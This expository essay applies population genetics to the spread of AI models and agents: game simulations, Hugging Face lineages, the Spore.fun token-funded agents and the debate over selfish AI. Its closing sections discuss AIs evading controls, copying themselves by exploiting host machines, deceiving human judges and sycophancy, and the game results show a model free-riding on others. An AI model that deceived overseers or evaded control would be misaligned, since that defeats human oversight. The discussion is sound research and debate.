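*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) used the same mathematics to rank game-playing agents, including versions of the Go program AlphaGo, versions of AlphaZero playing chess, simulated footballers and poker players. The method can rank agents that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library that includes α-Rank, the Elo system, which gives each chess player a single number, cannot do this.

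The method extends the earlier example, in which the population alternated between all A and all B, to any number of variants. Newcomers are again so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. Each newcomer is equally likely to be any of the other variants, and it takes over with probability ρ. Repeating this many times gives the share of time the population spends on each variant, called the *stationary distribution*.

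For rock-paper-scissors, Omidshafiei and colleagues used 50 agents and a selection strength of 0.1. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a lone Paper agent takes over a population of Rock agents 18% of the time, nine times the neutral chance. A lone Rock agent takes over a population of Paper agents about once in 100,000 attempts. The population keeps cycling from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, spending a third of its time on each. Someone who saw one takeover could predict the next, but would be wrong to conclude that either winner was the best of the three.

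α-Rank is a poor guide to how much luck matters, because it is meant for ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend a high selection strength, at which a better agent's takeover is almost certain and drift nearly vanishes. When two agents from the same population compete, the method also compares only their results against each other. It ignores how each does against copies of itself, so A's lead stays the same throughout a takeover.

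### Five models and a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) measured payoffs at every stage of a takeover. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with a known probability, called the risk. Splitting the target equally takes 20 units from each player, or 2 per round.

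The group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 in total when it is above 50%. Within any group, though, a player that contributes less than another has a higher expected payoff, unless disaster is certain, because both face the same pool and risk.

The study ran 3,950 games with five models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 1,500 of them, two models shared the six seats. These games covered every pair of models, every split of the seats and three levels of risk, with ten games for each combination.

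Gemini contributed 2 units in nearly every round, and groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In mixed games where the pool stood at 108 before the final round, the group would just reach the target if everyone contributed 2 units. Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of these cases, and Gemini in 0.1%. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Grok made the opposite mistake and continued to contribute after the pool was full.

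The researchers then calculated each model's long-run share using the Fermi rule at β = 1, assuming newcomers are rare. In a population of 6, all the agents play in one group. In a population of 30, each agent plays with five others drawn at random from the remaining 29. The table shows the models with the largest shares and how often the resulting populations would reach the target.

| Risk | Population of 6 | Target reached | Population of 30 | Target reached | Target reached if models are picked at random |
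|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen 89%, GPT 9% | 9% | Qwen 100% | 0% | 76% |
| 50% | Qwen 66%, GPT 26% | 28% | Gemini 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 90% | Qwen 47%, GPT 29%, Gemini 23% | 47% | Gemini 100% | 100% | 76% |

Missing the target does little harm at 10% risk but is disastrous at 90%. Even at 90%, selection in the population of 6 favours the model that causes the miss. The 47% is an average of how often each model reaches the target when it plays with copies of itself, weighted by its long-run share, rather than a count from games played after selection.

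### Why harming rivals pays in a small group

The measured payoffs at 90% risk explain the change of winner. In a group of six Gemini agents, each earns 20 units. If a Qwen agent replaces one of them, it earns 9.52 on average and the five remaining Gemini agents earn 9.16. The replacement cuts payoffs by more than half, but it leaves Qwen slightly ahead of the Gemini agents, which are its only competitors in a population of 6.

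Qwen's lead over Gemini is 0.36, 0.20, −0.08, 0.16 and 0.18 units with one, two, three, four and five Qwen agents in the game, respectively. Putting these values into the formula for ρ gives a lone Qwen agent a 26% chance of taking over, compared with 17% for a neutral newcomer. If Qwen takes over, each agent ends up with about 2 units instead of 20.

When one Qwen agent joins a larger population, most Gemini agents play in groups without it and still earn 20. The next table gives the average payoffs just after the Qwen agent arrives, calculated from the same measurements.

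| Population | Chance that a Gemini agent avoids the newcomer | Gemini earns | Qwen earns | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 9.16 | 9.52 | +0.36 |
| 7 | 17% | 10.97 | 9.52 | −1.45 |
| 8 | 29% | 12.26 | 9.52 | −2.74 |
| 30 | 83% | 18.13 | 9.52 | −8.61 |

Adding one agent can turn Qwen's lead over Gemini into a deficit. In the full calculation, Gemini is the long-run winner with seven or more agents at 90% risk and with eight or more at 50% risk. With 30 agents at 90% risk, a single Qwen agent has about a 4 in 10^31 chance of taking over a Gemini population.

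Here, population size determines which variant has the advantage as well as how far luck can override it. Earlier sections treated the advantage as fixed.

Taylor and colleagues describe a two-player game with the same reversal. An A agent earns slightly more than a B agent would against the same partner, 3.1 instead of 3 against an A and 1.02 instead of 1 against a B. But any agent earns about 2 units more when its partner is an A. Agents never meet themselves, so each B agent has one more A among its possible partners than each A agent does. In a small population, this outweighs A's slight advantage. A lone B newcomer is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer in populations of up to 30, while a lone A newcomer is so only in populations of more than 50. Biologists use the term *spite* for gaining by lowering rivals' payoffs, which works best when there are only two agents.

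### How firm the winners are

The winners of the six-player game depend on β. At β = 1, a lead of one unit out of 40 acts like a relative fitness of 2.7, or a selection coefficient of 172%, far larger than the 1% advantages in earlier examples. At β = 0.1, the same lead gives a coefficient of about 10%. In the population of 6, no model's long-run share then exceeds 34%, and GPT narrowly replaces Qwen as the leader at 50% and 90% risk. In the population of 30, Gemini still leads at those risks, with shares of 66% and 79%. The small population's result is therefore more sensitive to β, as expected when drift is strong.

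The predicted winner also depends on which models are included, because this kind of forecast compares only those models. GPT would win in the population of 6 at every risk level tested if Qwen were left out, and in the population of 30 at 50% and 90% risk if Gemini were left out.

The selection results all used one prompt, which contained two hints to split the contributions equally. When the researchers deleted those hints in games between copies of the same model, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7, and its groups reached the target. A Qwen agent that behaved this way in mixed games would no longer gain by contributing less than the other agents in its group. The study did not repeat the mixed games without the hints, so it is not known which model would win them.

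A long-run share of 100% also doesn't show how long a model takes to reach it. Suppose a population of 30 agents starts as all Qwen at 50% risk. A lone Gemini agent has about 8 chances in a million of taking over directly. A lone Claude agent has a 52% chance, and a lone Gemini agent then has an 87% chance against Claude. With all five models available, another model would replace Qwen after about 8 newcomers on average, compared with about 1,800 without Claude. Gemini's long-run share rounds to 100% in both cases, but a forecast for the next few years would depend on whether Claude was among the entrants.

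### Hundreds of simulated users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* does not assume that newcomers are rare. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies under instructions to be either collective or selfish, then turned them into computer code. This code played the games, so simulating 512 users for 2,000 generations took little compute. In each generation, every user had a small chance of switching model or attitude at random, which adds up to two or three switches across the population. These switches prevented any variant from taking over permanently.

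The researchers ran each combination of game and group size 100 times. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
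| Shared resource, such as a forest | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs made no difference, half of the users would be collective on average. Selection clearly worked against collective users in groups of 64. In groups of 4, it worked against them less strongly or even slightly favored them, probably because collective users were sometimes grouped only with each other. If half of all users are collective, a collective user's three partners are all collective one time in eight. With 63 partners, this practically never happens.

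Small groups can protect cooperation inside a large population, even though a small population encourages spite. In the six-player game, where the small group produced the worst behaviour, the group was the whole population, so a player that harmed the others in its group harmed all of its rivals. Among 512 users, a selfish user in a group of 4 harms only three of its 511 rivals.

The two studies also differ greatly in the strength of selection, although both set β to 1. The simulated users' payoffs run from 0 to 1, so a payoff lead of one fortieth of the range raises the chance of copying from 50% to 50.6%. In the six-player game, the same proportional lead raises it to 73%. In the simulation, weaker selection (β = 0.25) left two to three times as many collective users in the groups of 64, though they were still a minority.

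Drift remained visible even with 512 users. In the shared-resource game with groups of 64, selfish users of Claude averaged 38% of the population and selfish users of GPT 29%, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Over 100 runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs, so the leader must often have changed from one run to the next. In the shared-risk game, selfish users of GPT averaged 80%, with a standard error of about 1 point, so they would have led nearly every run.

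The winning instruction does not always predict behaviour well. With β = 4 and groups of 4, selfish users of Gemini made up 87% of the population in the shared-resource game, yet welfare was 94%. Gemini's "selfish" strategies preserve the resource well in small groups.

### What nobody has observed

In both studies, the payoffs came from real programs and models, but the copying was calculated with a formula, and no user chose or abandoned a model. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and its researchers call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". The analysis shows where imitation would lead, but not how soon, or whether real users imitate this way. Nobody has estimated β from real choices between models.

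The calculations also assume that copying is exact and that a model behaves the same way in every generation. In the market experiments, rewriting may have changed the agents even when survival was random. Vendors also regularly replace their models with new versions, and could easily replace those in the payoff table before a takeover that needs hundreds of newcomers happens.

The six-player calculation also omits some luck, because it uses expected payoffs, which average over whether the disaster happens. Real users would see only the actual outcome. At 90% risk, one in ten tables that miss the target keeps its savings anyway, and its members might look worth copying. In a population with many tables, this luck would add drift that the formula for ρ leaves out.

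A live experiment could test the prediction directly. Researchers would seat one Qwen agent with five Gemini agents at 90% risk and let agents copy one another by the Fermi rule until one model held all six seats. The calculation predicts that Qwen would take over in 26% of runs, compared with 17% under drift alone. Detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take about 140 runs.

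## What records of real model and agent lineages can show

A formula did the copying in the calculations just described, but people do it on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights and others download them, fine-tune them and publish the results. The site's records often name the model that a developer started from, so researchers can draw family trees of real models and see which branches grew.

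### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models. A developer who publishes a fine-tune can add a tag naming its parent, and they built family trees from these tags. They compared relatives only among fine-tunes. They left out merges, which combine the weights of several models, so that each model had at most one parent. They also left out compressed copies and small add-ons called adapters, because developers seldom build further models on them.

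This gave 191,072 parent-child links. For most of the site, the record covers only one generation of copying. Only 21% of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent, although a few chains in the wider data span nearly 40 generations.

The families differ greatly in size. Of the roughly 18.3 billion possible pairs of fine-tunes in the trees, 119.8 million are siblings, so two fine-tunes picked at random share a parent about 0.66% of the time. The figure would be the same if about 150 parents had equal numbers of children. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tunes.

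The tags are optional and nobody checks them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) tries to infer parentage from the probabilities that models assign to sample texts. Its best method found the right parent 74% of the time, compared with 17% or less for guessing. But the test trees had at most nine models, and the 74% figure depended on having the actual fine-tuning examples. With similar examples instead, the method still did better on average than one that compares models' outputs. In either case, it requires a list of the tasks the models were fine-tuned for. Correcting the tags of a whole website this way is not yet practical.

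Selection also requires child models to resemble their parents, and they do resemble them in ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted the benchmark scores of up to 2,934 Hugging Face models. Taking the models' family relationships into account raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores by as much as 7 to 10 percentage points.

### Traits that change from parent to child

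Laufer and colleagues also compared the traits that developers record for each model. About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses of the model, such as making pornography, yet many fine-tunes of Gemma models carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. Developers also listed fewer languages for children than for their parents, with a shift towards English. The children's model cards, the pages that document a model, were about half as long as their parents'.

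Laufer and colleagues call these one-way changes "drifts", but they are trends, not drift in the population-genetic sense. In the family trees, sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, because they had mostly changed in the same way. If the changes had been random, siblings would have differed more from each other than from their parent.

The trends arise between a parent and its child, so they are best called mutation bias and are not evidence of selection. Some of the bias comes from training tools, which insert a phrase such as "automatically generated" into the cards of about 30% of derivative models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits explain the trends. That may well be right, but the pressure would be acting on what people do to their copies. To find out whether a permissive licence helps a model leave more descendants,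 researchers would have to compare the number of fine-tunes from otherwise similar parents with different licences.

Another problem is that the researchers compared the total number of changes from licence X to licence Y with the total from Y to X, and these totals depend on how common each licence is. Suppose 900 children have parents with licence X, 100 have parents with licence Y, and a tenth of each group switches to the other licence. Then 90 children go from X to Y and only 10 from Y to X, even though the switching rate is the same. This probably does not explain the move towards Apache 2.0, because it was already one of the most common licences, but rates per parent would be more reliable than totals.

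Selection and mutation bias may push the length of model cards in opposite directions. Cards shrink from parent to child, but *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that popular models have longer cards than unpopular ones. If long cards attract developers, selection favours longer cards while copying shortens them, as in the earlier example of a useful instruction that a rewriting model tends to drop.

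### Why a snapshot cannot explain success

The largest family in 2026 is Alibaba's Qwen. A Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 82,506 from Google's models, and about 32,000 from Meta's Llama. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

Such totals depend on what counts as a derivative. That growth rate implies Qwen had roughly 110,000 derivatives at the start of 2026, yet Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* put the number above 113,000 by mid-2025. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. Qwen is well ahead on any of these counts, but they don't explain why.

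Chance alone can make some lineages much larger than others. In 2004 Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan described a neutral model of culture in which each newcomer usually copies a random person and occasionally invents something new. In this model, a few variants become very common and most stay rare. They found the same pattern in first names, pottery decoration and patents. Other processes can also produce it, so it is not evidence that people copy at random. But because random copying is enough to produce it, 52 models with 80% of the fine-tunes need not be better than the rest.

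On Hugging Face, early luck can also become permanent, because old models stay on the site. Suppose two equally good base models have one fine-tune each, and every new developer picks an existing fine-tune at random and uses the same base. The two shares will eventually settle, and every split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the models ends up with at least 90% of the fine-tunes. Once there are thousands of fine-tunes, each new one barely changes the shares, and the leader's position looks as stable as it would if the leader were the better model.

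In this example popular models attract more developers, but the process is still neutral because each model attracts them exactly in proportion to its current share. If the most popular model attracts more than its share, there is frequency-dependent selection in favour of whatever is already common. Hugging Face's design may cause this, because users can sort models by downloads or likes and, as Wu and colleagues point out, models near the top of a list are easier to find.

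Four explanations therefore fit the same download table: the leading model may be better, it may have been lucky early on, its owner may have marketed it well, or its popularity may have attracted more users. All four can be true at once.

Measuring more features of each model helps only a little. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of 66,909 models on a single day in February 2026. Given one model from the top 10% by downloads and one from the bottom 80%, their best program picked the more popular one about 86% of the time. Popular models' cards had more code examples, more links to papers and longer text. But the cards may not be why those models were popular. A large company may have both thorough documentation and a famous name, and developers may improve a card after its model becomes popular.

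A fitted "fitness" does not solve the problem. Bhandari and colleagues described the number of fine-tunes a model has at a given age as

c = e^(λΦ) − 1,

where Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the model ages and λ is its "relative fitness". Once Φ reaches 1, λ is simply the logarithm of one plus the final number of fine-tunes. A model that ends up with 100 has a λ of 4.6 and one that ends up with 1,000 has a λ of 6.9, whether the cause was quality or luck.

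Predictions from the curve can also be far off. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected the model DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. More than a year later, in May 2026, it had 24.8 million (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*).

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand note that automated tests and bots inflate them, while a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes. Model families can also rank very differently by downloads and by use. By March 2026 Llama had the second-highest total of downloads, at 476 million. Yet on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, its share among the leading open models had been zero since August 2025. DeepSeek had the largest share there in January 2026, with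 31%.

An experiment can separate the effects of quality and feedback, as Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed with music in 2006. About 14,000 people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Some saw no download counts, while the others belonged to one of eight separate groups and saw only their own group's counts. Seeing the counts made success more unequal, and different songs did well in different groups. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Hugging Face could run a similar test by hiding download counts from some users or showing them models in random order.

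### Estimating an advantage from a changing share

A record of shares over time gives more information than a snapshot. If variant A has share p and a steady advantage of s, its odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by ln(1 + s) each generation, which is close to s when s is small.

Suppose A's share rises from 10% to 14% in four generations. The log odds go from −2.20 to −1.82, a rise of 0.38, so s is about 0.095 per generation. (Without the approximation it is 0.100.)

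Drift could also have caused the rise. The variance of the change in share due to drift is p(1 − p)/Ne per generation, so the standard deviation over four generations is about √(4 × 0.1 × 0.9/Ne).

| | Ne = 50 | Ne = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change from drift in four generations | 8.5 points | 0.85 points |
| Observed rise of 4 points, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 95% range for s | −0.37 to 0.56 | 0.05 to 0.14 |

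The estimate of s is the same in both columns, but in the small population it is almost useless because A would often gain four points there without any advantage.

Waiting for more data helps less than one might expect, because drift accumulates too. Under the diffusion approximation, the strength of the evidence against drift, in standard deviations, is

√(Ne × s × gain in share).

If A continued to 90% at the same rate, the evidence would be 1.9 standard deviations with an Ne of 50 and 19 with an Ne of 5,000. Ne × s, which determines whether selection prevails, therefore also limits how clearly anyone can detect selection afterwards.

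Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading language models and counted new derivatives each month, leaving out copies that only change the file format. Qwen's share of the new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The log odds rose by 5.4 over those 25 months, an average of 0.22 a month, so Qwen's odds grew by about 24% a month.

Nobody knows Ne for developers' choices, but we can use the formula to find how small it would have to be for drift to explain Qwen's rise. If a generation is one month, the rise amounts to two standard deviations when Ne is 27. If thousands of developers had chosen independently every month, drift could not plausibly explain the rise. The case against drift would be weaker if most of them followed the same few tutorials, tools or accounts. Some choices were certainly not independent. A burst of spam distorted the figures for June 2024,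 and Hugging Face's third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a single account that republishes other developers' models in forms that are easier to fine-tune. Two standard deviations is also a lenient threshold for Qwen, which people are examining because it won.

Even if drift is ruled out, s measures the combined effect of everything that made developers prefer Qwen, including its range of sizes, the frequency of new releases and any marketing. Lambert and Brand date the start of Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Because the family keeps adding new models, s does not describe a single variant with a fixed advantage.

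Llama's record shows how extrapolating s can go wrong. Its share of new derivatives rose from 25% in November 2023 to 44% in August 2024, or 0.095 a month in log odds. At that rate it would have reached 81% by February 2026, but its actual share was 11%. Fitness is relative, so Llama could lose its advantage when competitors released better models, even though its existing models had not changed.

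### Tests against drift

The *frequency increment test* from population genetics tests for selection without requiring a known Ne. It divides each change in share by √(p(1 − p)t), where t is the time since the previous observation. Under drift alone, the results should scatter around zero with equal variance. A standard t-test then checks whether their average differs from zero, and the scatter provides the estimate of drift's strength.

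Here are two ways of going from 10% to 14% in four generations:

| Shares (%) | p-value, every generation | p-value, every second generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11.2, 11.8, 13.1, 14 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 10, 15, 11, 17, 14 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The steady rise is hard to attribute to drift, because drift strong enough to move the share by four points would also have pushed it down at times. The erratic rise looks like drift in a small population. The last column gives the test results for the same two histories after dropping every other observation, and both p-values change considerably.

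In 2017 Mitchell Newberry and colleagues applied this test to 36 English verbs with competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", using about two centuries of American texts. They could reject drift for only six, four of which had moved towards the irregular form. At the usual 5% level, 36 tests would produce about two false positives if drift were the only cause. They also found that drift was stronger for rarer words, as one would expect if each use of a word is a chance to copy it.

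Andres Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020. They agreed that chance plays a large part in language change, but found that the result for an individual word could depend on how researchers group the texts into periods. A word might show signs of selection when texts are grouped by decade but not when they are grouped another way. They advised caution in drawing conclusions from any single series.

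No published study has tested model lineages against a neutral model. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* applies drift theory to simulations and to networks trained for the purpose, and Bhandari and colleagues did not compare their fitted curves with a neutral model. Suitable data are available in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which combines weekly download figures since June 2020 with a tree showing which models derive from which.

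This test has the same grouping problem, since grouping the data by week, month or model release could change the answer. Anyone who runs it should choose the grouping before looking at the results, and correct for the number of families tested. They would also have to allow for growth. The numbers of users and models on the site both nearly doubled in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), so the strength of drift has probably changed over time. News coverage can also move thousands of developers at once and produce larger jumps than the test assumes. Simulating neutral copying with realistic growth and shared shocks, such as news coverage, would give a fairer comparison.

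### Agents that competed in public

Model families spread because people choose them. But in Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024, AI agents had to earn the right to copy themselves. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment in *Spore in the Wild*, using the agents' social media posts, their cryptocurrency transactions and interviews with the developers.

Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could launch a child with a slightly altered copy of its settings. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was programmed to shut down.

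The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants were gone. The original was still running, and its token was worth $1.1 million.

On average, each agent left two children in the first generation, three in the second, 0.67 in the third and 0.25 in the fourth. Reproduction rose and fell across the whole population, which suggests a shared cause rather than differences in the agents' settings. Hu and Rong argue that waves of speculation mattered more than any trait in an agent's code. People put large sums into the Adam and Eve tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before there was much evidence of what either agent could do.

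Adam and Eve had identical code, which also makes them the experiment's closest comparison of equals. Within weeks, Adam's posts rejected any human involvement in designing its offspring, while Eve's welcomed it. The two agents had stored different conversations, and their language model drew on these when it wrote new posts. One of the developers then proposed separate rules for the two branches, which would protect only Eve's from hostile traders. Any later difference in survival between the branches could have come from these rules, the stored conversations or luck.

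The developers also changed the launch procedure twice, because automated traders had ruined the early launches by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared. Later generations therefore faced different conditions from earlier ones. Improved survival after such a change would reflect the developers' work rather than selection among the agents.

Even without these complications, the population was so small that only the largest advantages could be detected. No generation had more than six agents, so by the rule of thumb for the drift barrier, chance would outweigh any advantage smaller than about 17%. A single family tree of fourteen agents also can't show whether the same lineages would have died out in a second run.

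## Arguments about which AI lineages will dominate

The Spore.fun agents relied on people to buy their tokens and repair their launch procedure. A separate debate is about how selection would affect more capable AI systems that depended less on people. It mostly concerns which traits would spread, such as obedience or selfishness, and much less which lineage would carry them or how soon.

### The case that selection favours selfish AI

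*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, in the sense that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

The premise about AI development rests on Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents vary because different users need different things. New agents resemble old ones because developers customise earlier versions, reuse their training data or imitate their behaviour. Companies also copy the designs that work best, so some variants spread faster than others. Competition favours agents with looser constraints. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law outperforms an agent told never to break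 it, because it has more options. Careful developers can't solve this by building altruistic agents, since other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete those.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026) makes a more conditional argument. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. It argues that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

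They also think breeding can turn into an ecosystem. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, compares imperfect control of AI reproduction to antibiotics. Drugs that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and measures that stop most AI systems from copying themselves would likewise favour those that can evade control.

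### Selection under human control

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has often favoured the opposite of selfishness, because breeders selected for meekness and obedience and killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

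On this view, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich call today's systems domesticated. An AI that copied itself without supervision would have "gone feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral AIs would be very dangerous. Domesticated systems can be dangerous too, since an army could select them for lethality, just as some people breed dogs to fight.

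*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with them and predicts a different problem. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic, so AI systems will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "selfish". A parent's devotion to a child is unselfish in the everyday sense but selfish in the evolutionary sense, because it helps spread the parent's genes. Boudry and Friederich give the example of cocker spaniels, whose genes spread because breeders like floppy ears. One could say the genes manipulate the breeders, but that doesn't make the dogs selfish. Evidence that selection acts on AI agents is therefore not yet evidence that they will seek power. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, whose work Pilgrim and colleagues cite, also reject the link in the title of their paper, *Selfishness is not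 the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

### Where the two sides disagree

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify openly published models and agent templates. Even if the original developer selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries for offensive capability. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that domestication doesn't require central control, since medieval farmers bred animals without a central programme. PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's essay in July 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*.

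Boudry adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type. Population genetics supports this for traits on which users disagree, since several variants can persist when each is fitter with some users and less fit with others. AIs could still converge on traits that nearly all users reward, such as merely appearing useful, an example from Hendrycks.

Another disagreement is over whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues expect that it will. Animal breeders selected for traits such as fur colour and milk production, which left the animals as easy to control as before, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. Boudry answers that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

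This dispute is about correlated traits, as in the token market, where selection for short answers also reduced accuracy. Selection for ability would make AI less controllable only if more capable variants also tended to be less controllable. Researchers could measure that correlation across existing agents. Chess programs are weak evidence about it because they can't act outside the game.

The sides also disagree about how much a breeder needs to understand. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, and that this can miss rare catastrophic failures. For instance, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is a risk but points out that dog breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing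 any genetics.

Judging AIs by their behaviour can also reward deception. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each AI gets. If an AI's fitness rises both with its real ability and with its success at deceiving the human judges, selection increases both traits. Harris suggests basing reproduction on performance at well-defined computational tasks instead.

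Boudry doubts that today's models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's deceptive markings evolved because they helped its ancestors reproduce, whereas a deployed model's deception doesn't affect whether anyone copies it. Developers also train the next version to avoid any deception they notice, but this doesn't remove the deception they miss. If deceptive variants passed tests more often and developers copied those that passed, selection would favor deception, as it did in the moth, whatever the models' motives.

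Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in the machines that hosted them. They concede that these abilities did not evolve. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, citing deaths from fossil-fuel pollution after countries rejected nuclear power. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close such a release is.

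### How faithful copying has to be

Hendrycks argues that any similarity between successive AI systems is enough for selection to apply. This is correct for a single generation, but selection builds complex traits only if its effects accumulate over generations.

In a 2007 blog post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally produce spin-offs, but that a spin-off only loosely resembles its parent. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection can accumulate over at most about four generations. Bad companies still fail, so the remaining ones are better on average, but selection alone doesn't keep improving their successors. Genes, by contrast, persist for so long that a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread through a population and still be the basis for the next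 improvement.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the result depends on copying. Suppose selection among parents raises some trait by S in every generation, and offspring keep a fraction h of their parents' total departure from the original average. The population's gain then levels off at

hS/(1 − h).

With h = 0.5, the gain never exceeds S, which is one generation's worth of selection. It levels off at 9S with h = 0.9 and at 99S with h = 0.99.

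In 1982, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already offered a possible answer to Yudkowsky. They treated a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes. A routine can spread from firm to firm even if no firm has offspring, though people still have to copy it accurately.

Computers can copy a prompt or a file of model weights almost perfectly, which removes Yudkowsky's objection for exact copies but also removes most of the variation. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in complex cells of at most one per ten billion DNA letters copied. At one error per ten billion characters, only about five in a million copies of a 50,000-character prompt would contain any change. Nearly all variation among AI agents must come from people or models rewriting them, and these rewrites may change every copy in the same direction. If AI systems became more deceptive over time, this mutation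 bias could be the cause, even if no one favoured the deceptive ones.

Harris gives a related result for AIs that design their successors. Without further assumptions, their average fitness can fall towards zero, since an AI may design successors worse than itself. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself, fitness concentrates on the highest value the process can reach.

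Boudry and Friederich also point out that developers share innovations across lineages. A trait can therefore reach every family of models without any one family replacing the others.

### Population size and chance

Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks uses them, do not include the number of competing individuals. Neither the reply by Müller and colleagues nor Boudry's two essays mention population size or drift. Boudry and Friederich come closer when they say that one feature of a typical Darwinian process is that success depends on an individual's own traits and not on accident. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking AI systems for five properties: autonomous copying, lasting heredity, ways of varying, selection pressures and access to the outside world. These checks can establish whether a system could evolve, but predicting which lineage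 will dominate would also require the population size (N), the effective population size (Ne) and the selection coefficient (s).

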